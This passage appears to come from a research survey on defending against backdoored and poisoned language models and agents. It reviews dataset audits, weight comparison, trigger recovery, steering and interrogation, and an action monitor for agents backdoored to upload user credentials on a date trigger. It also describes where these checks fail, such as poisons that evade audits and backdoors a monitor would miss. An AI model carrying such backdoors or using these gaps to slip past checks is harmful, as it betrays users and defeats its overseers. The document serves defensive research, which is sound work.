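A developer might fine-tune a small model on a supplier's dataset and test the result before using the data. Homeopathic learning, in which clean data brings out a backdoor that the poisons alone don't produce, can defeat this check. Clarke and colleagues kept the training set at 30,000 lists of numbers and varied how many came from the model told to answer in German. When all the lists came from that model, the trained model never answered in German, so an audit of that dataset alone would have found nothing. When 30% did and the rest were clean, the trained model answered users called Michael in German 58.7% of the time.

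The developer would have to repeat the test with the other data mixed in, and even then a test that mentions no one named Michael would miss the backdoor. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that reveal a sample's source, such as a supplier's own templates or tags, before mixing datasets. They have not tested this, and it would help only when the trigger is such a feature. A developer can't remove every name or phrase that might be a trigger.

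### Testing the finished model

The developer can also examine the model itself. Most methods for this were designed for people who download a model and have no training data. *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to* points out that these methods tend to assume a lot, such as the shape of the trigger, examples of the bad behaviour or the poisoned training set. The post describes a method that compares the suspect model with a second one. A backdoor involving Harry Potter scored 200 standard deviations above normal, but the prompts contained the trigger.

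*Watch the Weights* (2025) looks for behaviours that fine-tuning added, using only the fine-tuned model and the base model it came from. Comparing the two can't reveal a backdoor from pretraining, because the base model would have it too.

Qin, Hua and colleagues assume that the developer knows what the backdoor does but not what triggers it. They look for changes to the model's internal values that cause the known behaviour, then interpret those changes to work out the trigger. They consider only triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", not arbitrary strings. The method recovered triggers from simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

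In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested whether a developer could switch off a backdoor without first finding its trigger. They tried steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal values while it writes, on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They chose the numbers using six questions that Anthropic had used to build a detector for backdoored behaviour. The steering worked no better than adding random numbers, and no single setting switched off the backdoors across a family of models without breaking them. Numbers calculated from the trigger worked better, but a developer who already knows the trigger has little need for this method. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers.

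The failure concerns steering, so it does not show that detectors of this kind never work. But Halloran and Bhatt report that later work found such detection brittle and highly dependent on the poison rate, which is a bad sign for detecting attacks that use few samples.

Questioning the model has similar limits. When Draganov and colleagues asked poisoned models directly about their preferences, a second model flagged something suspicious in 100% of tests, compared with 30% for a clean model. This worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. An automated auditor that held longer conversations could hardly distinguish the poisoned models from the clean one, whether or not the preference depended on a trigger.

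### Watching what an agent does

A backdoored agent does damage through its actions, and a program can check each action before it happens. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that does this for their backdoored agents, which upload the user's credentials when the date is in 2026. A classifier with 66 million parameters rates every command as safe, doubtful or critical. If the rating is critical, a larger model reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the command.

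The classifier alone caught every malicious command but also flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones. Adding the larger model reduced false alarms to 1.73% while still catching every malicious command, with an average delay of about half a second per command. With a smaller model as the judge, the monitor missed two malicious commands that the classifier had caught.

The monitor works without the model's weights, its training data or the trigger. But the base-rate problem still applies in deployment. If one command in 10,000 were malicious, there would be about 173 false alarms for every real one. That may be tolerable when a false alarm only requires the user to approve a command, though people who approve many harmless commands may stop reading them.

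Every malicious command in the test was the same upload to the same address. That command wasn't in the classifier's training data, which is encouraging, but the test doesn't show how well the monitor would detect other kinds of attack. The monitor would be of little use against a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, because saving a file with a subtle flaw looks like ordinary work.

The researchers also tested two checks on the model before use. In one, they raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often, and gave the agent requests without the trigger. At a temperature of 2, the backdoored agents attempted the upload on 2% to 4% of these requests, compared with at most 0.6% at zero. An agent trained only on clean examples never attempted it in 12,000 trials. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger, but has to be able to recognise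 the malicious command, which the researchers did by searching for its exact text.

The other check measures how far fine-tuning moved the weights. They moved 2.2 times as far in the smaller backdoored agent as in a clean agent trained by the same method, and about 1.5 times as far in the larger one. But about half of the backdoored agents' training examples were poisoned, and a few dozen poisons would probably move the weights much less. A developer facing a weak adversary would know the training method exactly but would still struggle to use this check, because they would need a copy of the data without the poisons to train a clean agent for comparison.
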